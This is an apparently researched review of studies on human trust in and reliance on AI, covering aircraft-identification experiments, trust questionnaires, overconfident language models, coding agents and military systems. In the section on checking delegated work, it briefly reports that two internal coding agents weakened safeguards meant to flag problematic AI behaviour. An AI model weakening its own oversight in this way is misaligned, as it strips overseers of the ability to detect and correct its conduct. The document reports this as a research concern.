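People may also use a machine they say they don't trust. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They varied the features of each technology and asked people how far they trusted it and whether they were willing to use it. People were more willing to use AI than to trust it, which Kreps and colleagues call the trust paradox. They also looked for beliefs that might explain the gap, such as the expectation that AI will improve efficiency.

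This is limited evidence about behaviour, because the survey didn't involve using the technology. Willingness to use a technology is another stated attitude and, like trust, may not predict what people do. A gap between the levels of trust and willingness also doesn't show how well one predicts the other. If everyone's willingness were exactly one point above their trust, the gap would be large, but trust would predict willingness perfectly.

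It can also make sense to use something one distrusts. A passenger who thinks a self-driving car is fairly dangerous may still choose it over a ride with a tired friend. Lee and See's definition of trust allows for this, because it doesn't include a person's alternatives.

Some experiments that recorded what people did found the same kind of gap. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one by Schmitt and colleagues, in which people answered reading comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Their stated trust differed substantially from their behaviour, which the researchers called a "trust reliance paradox". In another, Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. But the paper also cites work by Yu and colleagues that found a strong relationship between stated trust and behaviour,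 so the gap doesn't appear in every task.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest experiment here, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

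Participants first practised identifying five aircraft and learned whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After most of their answers, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that testing and training were still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

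Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. This supports the idea that self-confidence affects reliance.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They expected people with no background to reject AI, people with a little to be overconfident about it, and people with a lot to judge it well. Their statistical model fits this pattern:

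| Measure of AI background | Switched at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the highest scores is less certain than the rise. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so there were few real experts. The model's published coefficients also imply that the 16% in the last row is for a combined score of 1, but the highest score anyone got was 0.86. At 0.86, the model would predict about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background.

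The bigger problem is that the 25% switching figure combines automation bias with good use of the AI. It includes people who abandoned a wrong answer because the AI gave the right one, as well as people the AI misled. An additional analysis by Horowitz and Kahn helps a little. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that improved the result, out of all those that changed it, rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence that background helps people judge advice, although people with a background in AI may differ from others in many ways.

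The evidence on trust is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn measured it with seven statements about AI, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting", and conclude that people with more positive attitudes are more likely to follow AI advice. The simple averages broadly support this, since the least trusting people switched their answers least. But in the four models that also account for AI background, the coefficient for attitudes is negative in all four and clearly significant in only one. If higher scores mean more positive attitudes, as the label suggests, the models do not support the conclusion.

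Trust did seem to affect how people used other information. People with above-average trust switched noticeably more when they read that the AI had been tested extensively. People with below-average trust paid less attention to that description, so a manufacturer's test results may do little to persuade those who doubt AI most.

### Cadets with the same stated trust but fewer errors

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets three years after the original 2022 survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

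The cadets and the public stated nearly equal trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made hardly any difference to the public.

Attitudes to AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice either. Kahn and colleagues' model also included AI background, practice scores, age and sex, but being a cadet was the only significant predictor. The estimate for attitudes was small and positive (0.071, standard error 0.116), but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

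AI background did not predict the errors, which makes the cadets' advantage harder to explain. The cadets knew far more about AI than the public did, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and training helped them. But if knowledge of AI were the main reason, people who knew more about it should also have made fewer errors than others in their own group.

The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, the public did little better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that might know more. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score on five aircraft is a rough measure of ability.

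Other differences between the two groups could also matter. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. That reply is reasonable for the ability to recognise a wing, but less so for the willingness to believe an algorithm. The cadets were also all at one American academy and 72% male, while the public came from nine countries and was 43% male. People were not assigned to West Point at random, so selection may explain part of the difference.

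### How to score responses to advice

Kahn and colleagues measured calibration through behaviour. They sorted participants' responses to AI advice into four categories, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Switched to the advice | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Correct use | "Algorithm aversion": public 718, cadets 229 |
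| Wrong advice | "Automation bias": public 143, cadets 20 | Correct rejection |

Both kinds of mistake can be fatal. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of rejecting correct advice. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

The error rates depend on which trials the researchers count. The public made 143 errors in 1,592 trials (9.0%), and the cadets made 20 in 516 (3.9%). But people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, so about 796 of the public's trials and 258 of the cadets' should have involved wrong advice. The error rates in those trials are about 18.0% for the public and 7.8% for the cadets.

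Kahn and colleagues' model gives rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, twice the raw figures, because it includes only trials with wrong advice. The cadets' rate is less than half the public's on either basis, but the higher figures are more useful for judging a different system. If software were wrong in 10% of cases rather than 50%, and people still followed 18% of its wrong advice, they would make this error in 1.8% of all cases.

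The results for correct advice are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that the two groups were equally reluctant to follow correct advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone whose first answer was already correct would therefore count as averse to advice she agreed with.

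The researchers appear to have counted every trial with AI advice, rather than only those in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 702 members of the public doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 trials with it (702 × 5 × 4/9), and the 236 cadets about 524. The actual totals were close to this, at 1,592 and 516. If they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, the public would have rejected about 90% of correct advice (718/796), which is hard to believe.

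A rough correction is possible if people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers:

| Estimate | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with right advice | 796 | 258 |
| First answer already right | 414 | 199 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice could help | 382 | 59 |
| Kept the wrong answer despite right advice | 304 of 382 (80%) | 30 of 59 (51%) |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 143 of 414 (35%) | 20 of 199 (10%) |

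On these assumptions, the cadets were better at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. But the estimates for right advice depend heavily on how accurate the first answers were, and the real rounds had a time limit that practice did not. If first answers were right 65% of the time for the public and 70% for the cadets, the shares who kept a wrong answer would be 72% and 62%. The published 45% therefore doesn't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI advice, or how far apart they were. The cadets' advantage with wrong advice is more certain, because the correction makes it larger.

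Recording the first answer avoids this problem. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, both of which use only the trials in which advice could change the result:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps after wrong advice.

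Suppose advice could correct a doctor's first answer in 20 cases and mislead her in 10. If she accepts 15 of the corrections and 4 of the misleading suggestions, she scores 75% on the first measure, the share of corrections accepted, and 60% on the second, the share of misleading suggestions rejected. A doctor who accepts all advice scores 100% and 0%, and one who ignores it all scores 0% and 100%. Better calibration requires raising one score without lowering the other. Among the dermatologists, higher trust went with accepting more of the corrections and rejecting fewer of the misleading suggestions.

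Researchers haven't agreed on how to judge whether people rely on a machine appropriately. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older approach, based only on whether people ended up following right or wrong advice. Under that approach, a person who was right all along counts as relying appropriately on the machine, even if she ignored it. The other two studies assessed whether the machine's influence helped or harmed.

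Asking people for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Someone who has already committed to an answer has thought about the problem and may be less willing to change her mind. Twenty of the 22 studies asked for a first answer. In the German screening programme, by contrast, radiologists could see that the software had tagged an examination as normal before they read the images. Experiments that ask for a first answer could therefore underestimate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

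### Faults in trust questionnaires

The questionnaires may partly explain the weak link between trust and behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn's seven statements, which Kahn and colleagues reused, are about AI in general. Someone can find AI exciting and still doubt that a particular algorithm recognises aircraft. Scores on such a questionnaire would probably predict behaviour poorly even if people always acted on their trust in the particular machine.

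A single score can also hide opposite opinions. This table shows the percentage of people who agreed with some of the seven statements minus the percentage who disagreed:

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| It is exciting | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| It is dangerous | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| It is more accurate than humans, on balance | −6.9 | 26.6 |
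| It is sinister | −32.8 | 6.9 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI and more worried about its dangers, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score. They were also much less likely to agree that AI is more accurate than people, the statement most relevant to accepting its advice. Their answers to that statement fit their behaviour better than their overall score does, although Kahn and colleagues did not test whether those answers predicted individual errors.

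Measuring trust and distrust separately, as the National Academies committee recommended, can distinguish people who may behave differently with a machine. A person who scores high on both may use the machine readily but check it often, while someone who scores low on both may not care. A single scale from distrust to trust would put both people in the middle. Razin and Feigh trace the idea to 1998 work by Lewicki and colleagues, and report that researchers have since repeated and validated the approach many times.

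The wording of the items can also lead people towards an answer. A statement such as "I trust the agent" encourages agreement, and "sinister" is a loaded word. Someone who chose "somewhat agree" for every item would score 75% of the maximum on a questionnaire with only favourable statements. Horowitz and Kahn used four favourable and three unfavourable statements, so the same person would score about 54%, close to neutral. Mixing the statements reduces the distortion, but only if researchers don't read the total as a pure measure of trust.

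Many questionnaires have had little testing. Razin and Feigh found many competing scales with uneven evidence behind them, so researchers new to the subject struggle to choose one and often write their own. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that each used several questions to measure trust in AI, and found that definitions and scales varied widely. Some of the studies linked trust to an intention to use AI, but intention is also self-reported and doesn't measure what people do.

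Using an established questionnaire doesn't solve the problem if researchers change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines one widely used trust scale, warns that altering the scale's components can easily invalidate it. If a researcher dropped the items about suspicion to save time, for example, the remaining questions would measure something different under the same name.

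*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues tested the 12-item trust scale on current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, as scores on a valid measure should. Scores on the short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Because the short version takes seconds to complete, researchers could use it several times during a task and compare each answer with what the person does next.

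Behaviour can be as hard to interpret as a questionnaire when researchers record nothing else. Kohn and colleagues distinguish between passively letting a machine continue and actively accepting its recommendation, and a person may do one readily but not the other. People can also take the same action for different reasons. Suppose two pharmacists each accept 95% of an AI system's suggested doses, including most of the wrong ones. The first trusts the system completely, while the second doubts it but has no time to check. Counting accepted suggestions would not distinguish them, and a questionnaire would identify only the first as a risk. With both measures, their employer could see that the first needs practice with the system's mistakes and the second needs fewer prescriptions to check.

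## Whether findings from older automation and laboratories hold for today's AI in use

Most of the evidence on what causes trust comes from studies in which people ran simulated plants, watched gauges or identified aircraft with a machine that did one job. Many people now work with language models, which can answer almost any question in fluent prose. Others hand whole tasks to AI agents built on these models, which use files and software and can work for hours with little help. Researchers disagree about how far the older findings apply to these systems.

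### What each side predicts

One side holds that people judge every machine by the same cues, above all by whether it works, so decades of research on autopilots and alarms also applies to AI. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler give part of the case for this in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, arguing that people's interactions with computers and with AI have a similar foundation, and that organisations introduce AI for much the same reason they introduced automation, to improve performance.

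The other side argues that systems that converse, learn, change with updates and fail unpredictably need new evidence. Göndöcs and colleagues give arguments for this side too. Machine-learning systems are less predictable because they work with probabilities, and they can match experts at one task but fail at a problem people find easy. The review also identifies 24 factors, from studies published between 2018 and 2024, that affect how well people and AI perform together. Many of these factors influence each other, so a finding about one may not hold once the others change. But the review doesn't measure how strong these connections are, so it can't show which older findings fail.

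| Question | If older findings carry over | If AI needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What raises trust? | Mainly seeing the system succeed | Also confident wording, even when the answer is wrong |
| Do people notice errors? | Yes, especially on easy tasks | Often not, because wrong answers read as well as right ones |
| Does experience correct trust? | Yes, though slowly | Less, because ability differs between tasks and changes with updates |
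| Do people check delegated work? | Less as successes accumulate | Less from the start, because checking can take hours |

Both sides could be partly right, because people may reason about AI just as they reason about autopilots and still get worse results. For example, Guo and Yang's model of trust as a running estimate assumes that people see at once whether the machine has succeeded and that its ability stays the same, but neither is usually true of a language model.

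### Confident wording

Unlike a warning light, which is either on or off, a language model can begin an answer with "I'm certain" or "I think", and these phrases may not match how often it is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes an experiment on how people respond to such phrases. Bilingual participants saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the beginning of a model's response. They chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. The researchers picked difficult questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, so that participants could rely little on their own knowledge.

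When a response began with a phrase expressing certainty, people relied on it about 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. The risk of relying on a wrong answer was highest in Japanese, nearly 1.6 times the risk in English.

That risk depends on the model as well as the user. Suppose people rely on 66 of every 100 confidently worded answers. If 30% of those answers are wrong, people rely on about 20 wrong answers, but if 5% are wrong, they rely on about three. The users behave the same way in both cases, so a developer could prevent most of the harm by making the model's wording match its accuracy.

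The experiment probably overstates the effect of wording in ordinary use, because participants saw only the beginning of each response and had little else to judge it by.

People can see an AI system's stated certainty, but often can't tell whether the system is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the effects of stated certainty and correctness in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7.

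| | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI expressed high certainty | 5.88 | |
| AI expressed low certainty | 5.63 | 0.25 |
| AI's advice was right | 5.82 | |
| AI's advice was wrong | 5.68 | 0.14 |

(These are averages over three groups, two of which also received explanations. The explanations made no significant difference to confidence.)

Both differences are small, and people were almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Responding more to the system's certainty than to its accuracy can be reasonable if the system is usually right when it is certain. The ratings describe people's confidence in their own decisions, which can be high even when they have ignored the AI.

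Earlier experiments showed that people respond when a machine displays its uncertainty, and this finding seems to carry over to today's AI. The second side is right that this cue has become less dependable, at least for models that often sound certain when they are wrong.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In one experiment, participants answered questions with help from a model called Theta and were more confident when it was wrong. The experiment is from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), which is mainly about which mental capacities people attribute to a language model.

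| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their answer | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| Asked a follow-up question | 34% | 29% |
| Time per question | 70.7 seconds | 62.5 seconds |

Participants were still more accurate when Theta was right, so its correct answers helped them. But they spent about 12% less time on the questions it got wrong, which most needed checking.

The researchers suggest that people's intuitions may have been wrong on the questions Theta answered correctly. A right answer would then have surprised them and made them look more closely, whereas they would have easily accepted a wrong answer that fitted their intuition. If so, people check a model when it disagrees with them. This works well for a radiologist with years of practice, but poorly for someone who consults the model because she doesn't know the answer.

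The result does not show that errors themselves make people confident, because the questions Theta got wrong may have differed in other ways from those it got right. Researchers could settle this by giving some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) reports a controlled study of systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Participants' comments indicated that the relevance of the information and their own background knowledge strongly shaped their trust. Some ignored the explanations that came with an answer when they felt sure of the topic. This resembles Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, and is some evidence that findings from older automation hold for today's AI.

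*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can raise trust even when the cited pages barely support the claim. Users can discover the problem by opening the link, but if they only notice that a link is there, they see just another sign of confidence. The paper itself examines real conversations with language models, in which users meet many such cues at once. But conversations rarely record what users believe or decide afterwards, so it may be unclear whether someone who stops asking questions was satisfied or went to look elsewhere.

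### Accepting AI as a tool and as an agent

People may also treat a machine that acts for them differently from one that only helps them. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combines 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. Each effect size compares people's acceptance of an AI system with their acceptance of a person doing the same job.

On average, people accepted AI slightly less than humans (d = −0.15, 95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08). A randomly chosen person would accept the human more than another randomly chosen person would accept the AI about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so the average describes few situations well. Acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, other things being equal.

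Li and colleagues expected acceptance to depend on whether people see AI as a tool, valued for usefulness and ease, or as an agent, judged more like a person. For three features, the two perspectives predict opposite effects:

| Feature of the AI | Expected for a tool | Expected for an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, not specialised | More acceptance | Less | More (0.28) |
| Costs money to use | Less | More | More (0.37), but a few studies drive it |
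| Involves the user more | Less | More | No clear difference (0.05) |

Each perspective therefore correctly predicts one result, and the third result fits neither. Li and colleagues stress how much the agent perspective adds, but they sorted the features by theory and did not compare people who saw the same AI as a tool with people who saw it as an agent. They recommend that future research do so.

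Other results are easier to relate to the older literature. People accepted AI less when it carried out tasks than when it only gave advice (−0.34), much as West Point cadets in 2016 trusted technology that informs more than technology that decides. Capability had the largest effect (0.48), which supports the view that performance matters. Human-like features lowered acceptance (−0.38), although Kaplan and colleagues had found them among the predictors of trust in AI.

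Reliability made no significant difference (−0.08), but this is a less serious problem for the first side than it seems. Li and colleagues treated reliability as consistency and low error, and counted capability separately when people thought the AI was better than humans at the task. Someone deciding between a program and a person may care mostly about which is better. The analysis also compares different studies, whereas an experiment that varies one machine's error rate holds everything else constant.

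Acceptance, as Li and colleagues use the term, covers favourable beliefs about AI, comfort with relying on it, the decision to use it and the first use. Some of these resemble trust, while others are closer to reliance. Acceptance also differs from trust in the AI because it is judged relative to a person. Suppose Anna rates her trust in a diagnostic program at 8 out of 10 and in her doctor at 9, while Ben rates his at 4 for the program and 3 for his doctor. Anna would count as reluctant to accept AI and Ben as favouring it, although she trusts the program twice as much as he does.

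Only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes came from real settings, so even most of the 160 results they classed as behavioural must come from hypothetical scenarios. These results provide little evidence about people who have used an AI agent for months and know where it tends to fail.

### Why uneven ability makes calibration harder

Knowing where an agent fails is difficult because its ability can differ greatly between tasks that seem similar. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines it in the company's own coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18 the agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which models learn, but in only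 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

A researcher who expected the average of the two rates, 52%, on every task would be off by 27 percentage points on both tasks, trusting the agents too little with monitoring and too much with serving code.

She could learn a separate success rate for each kind of task, but that takes much more experience. After ten tasks of one kind, an estimate of a success rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 20 kinds of task, she would need to watch 200 tasks to get even these rough estimates.

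By then the agents might have changed. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed, without intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An employee who still relied on her experience from March would have expected half the October success rate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to the agents, so some of the increase may come from people learning what to delegate rather than from more capable agents.

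Updates can also make a system worse in some respects. Axios' *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI's model o3 made up answers more than twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on one test, although it also answered more questions and got more of them right. Suppose the old model answers 60 of 100 questions, getting 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines the rest. The new one answers 90, getting 58 right and 32 wrong. It gives more correct answers, but the share of its answers that are correct falls from 75% to 64%. A user who had learned to believe the old model whenever it answered would trust the new one too much.

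OpenAI's 25% is the share of complex coding tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The other 75% may include tasks that agents finished with some help, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes them all as failures.

Delegating a task with a 25% chance of success can also be sensible. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a programmer needs 20 minutes to check the agent's work. Trying the agent first will save her an average of 45 minutes (25% of three hours), and checking will take 20. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

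The calculation depends on recognising failures, which may be harder when the task is monitoring. Broken code often fails visibly when someone runs it, but an agent that misses a problem in a training run may report nothing, just as it might if there were no problem. People may therefore need to check an agent more carefully on the task where it succeeds 79% of the time than on the one where it succeeds 25% of the time.

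### Whether people check delegated work

Laboratory research on complacency suggests that people will check AI agents less as they see the agents succeed. Checking delegated work also takes much more effort than checking did in most of those experiments. Skitka's students could look at a gauge, while an agent's user may have to review work that would have taken a person a day.

People are delegating larger tasks to AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year.

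If reviewing an eight-hour task takes two hours, a user who delegates three such tasks a day has six hours of reviewing. She could accept some of the work unread, delegate less, or have another program check it. Johnston and colleagues' usage data can't show which of these users choose, because the data measure reliance, and people may rely on an agent even if they check its work line by line.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that people stay involved when they give work to an AI agent. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may mean that someone caught an error or that someone answered the agent's question. Where there was no intervention, a researcher may still have checked the whole result and found nothing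 to correct. OpenAI's researchers also know far more about AI than most users, so their habits may be a poor guide to those of an accountant or a lawyer.

Someone who relies on software to check an AI agent has to know whether the agent can change that software. Research on autopilots did not have to consider this problem, because a pilot can compare an autopilot with instruments that the autopilot can't alter. According to an OpenAI incident report from October, mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

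The older research therefore gives good reason to expect users to become complacent about AI agents, but these records don't show whether they do. Researchers could test this directly by putting known errors into delegated work and recording how many users find them after 10, 50 and 200 successful tasks.

### Soldiers with armed drones and robots

Military exercises can test findings about trust in conditions closer to those where mistakes matter. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army research programme that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. The events ranged from a table-top war game, in which soldiers considered weapons that might exist in 2030 and 2040, to live firing with an armed drone and a four-legged robot carrying a gun.

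In one exercise, researchers stayed with soldiers for a month, from before their training on new equipment until after mock battles. They attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators' uniforms and filmed the wider scene. Eleven platoon members who trained with and used an armed drone also completed trust questionnaires before and after training, after platoon missions and after larger company missions. These repeated measures avoid the "snapshots" that Guo and Yang criticized.

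Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the recordings when they published, so their paper doesn't show how trust changed. The live firing, in which 18 soldiers in three groups used drones that performed with different levels of success, could directly test the finding that reliability raises trust. But the test will be weak because, with about six soldiers in each group, two groups' average ratings would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Hancock and colleagues' average effect for performance in laboratory experiments was 0.71, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected.

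The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six assigned soldiers could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. In laboratory experiments, machines usually give wrong answers at a planned rate, whereas these soldiers saw machines stop working altogether. A soldier who sees a drone break has reason to doubt its durability, but not necessarily its ability to choose a target.

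Mezzacappa and colleagues argue that existing questionnaires miss what is particular to trusting a weapon in battle, because researchers tested them mostly on civilians or young service members with little field experience. The team wrote new questions in which soldiers compared the machine with a human comrade at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The answers did not group as they should in a measure of trust, and the team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. Some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

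This failure confirms the earlier finding that new trust questionnaires often have weaknesses. To learn whether the older ones would have worked better with the same soldiers, researchers would have to compare how well each questionnaire predicts what the soldiers do with the weapon.

### Pilots and AI-controlled aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved its dogfighting software from simulators to a modified F-16 called the X-62A. According to Defense One, the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the software fought a mock battle against a human pilot in another F-16. Two pilots were aboard the AI-controlled aircraft for safety.

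The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is encouraging evidence about the software but little evidence of trust, since a pilot who is watching closely and knows he can take over may leave the software on without trusting it. There were also only 21 flights, so even if none had needed an intervention, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

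DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in early live flights but some differences from the simulated results, and a later account in Defense One also mentions gaps between simulation and flight. The programme's instructor pilots first get to know the software in simulation, so trust that matched its performance there may not match its performance in the air. Neither account measures whether the pilots adjusted their trust.

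In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues studied nine pilots who managed a mission in live flight while an autonomous system controlled their aircraft in dogfight scenarios. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and when they disengaged the system. Disengagement, workload and how often pilots checked on the system all appeared to be possible signs of trust, and the researchers used ordinary trust ratings to validate them.

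This suggests that the laboratory link between trust and monitoring also holds in flight. But if the researchers compared one overall score for each of the nine pilots, only a correlation above about 0.67 would be significant. Highland and colleagues also hadn't yet worked out whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right, so their experiment did not test calibration.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by Air Combat Evolution, Smith and Schnell (2026) examined how pilots should divide their attention between the autonomous system and their other tasks. They tested an aid that guides pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. With the aid, pilots performed better, trusted the system more and had a lower mental workload. Laboratory experiments with software that recommended plans had similarly found that a well-designed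 display can improve both trust and performance without increasing workload.

However, the autonomous system's control was only simulated, so the pilots were not depending on software that could make a fatal mistake. A rise in trust also doesn't show that the extra trust was warranted.

The weak link between stated trust and behaviour has also appeared among military aviators, though in a simulator. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 17 aviators perform several tasks at once with the option of using automation. It concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough to predict when they would use it. This agrees with the low average correlation in Patton's review, but the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use, because with 17 people only a correlation of about 0.48 or more would normally reach statistical significance.

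### Radiologists in routine work

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In daily practice in the German breast-screening programme, radiologists dismissed about half of the software's alerts, so they did not always defer to it when it disagreed with them.

This does not contradict the experiment. The radiologists in the programme had already judged the images when an alert appeared, which may have made the alert easier to resist. Most alerts in routine screening are also false, so a radiologist can dismiss half of them and still accept many that are wrong. The counts alone don't show whether the dismissed alerts pointed to cancers, so the experiment's main finding remains untested in this setting.

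Routine practice also includes safeguards that the experiment left out. Only about half of the accepted alerts led to a recall, presumably because the conference that reviews suspicious cases rejected the rest. A radiologist who trusts the software's alerts too much may therefore do less harm in a clinic than the experiment suggests. But if both radiologists miss a tumour in images that the software has tagged as normal, the case never reaches the conference, so the conference can't correct the mistake.
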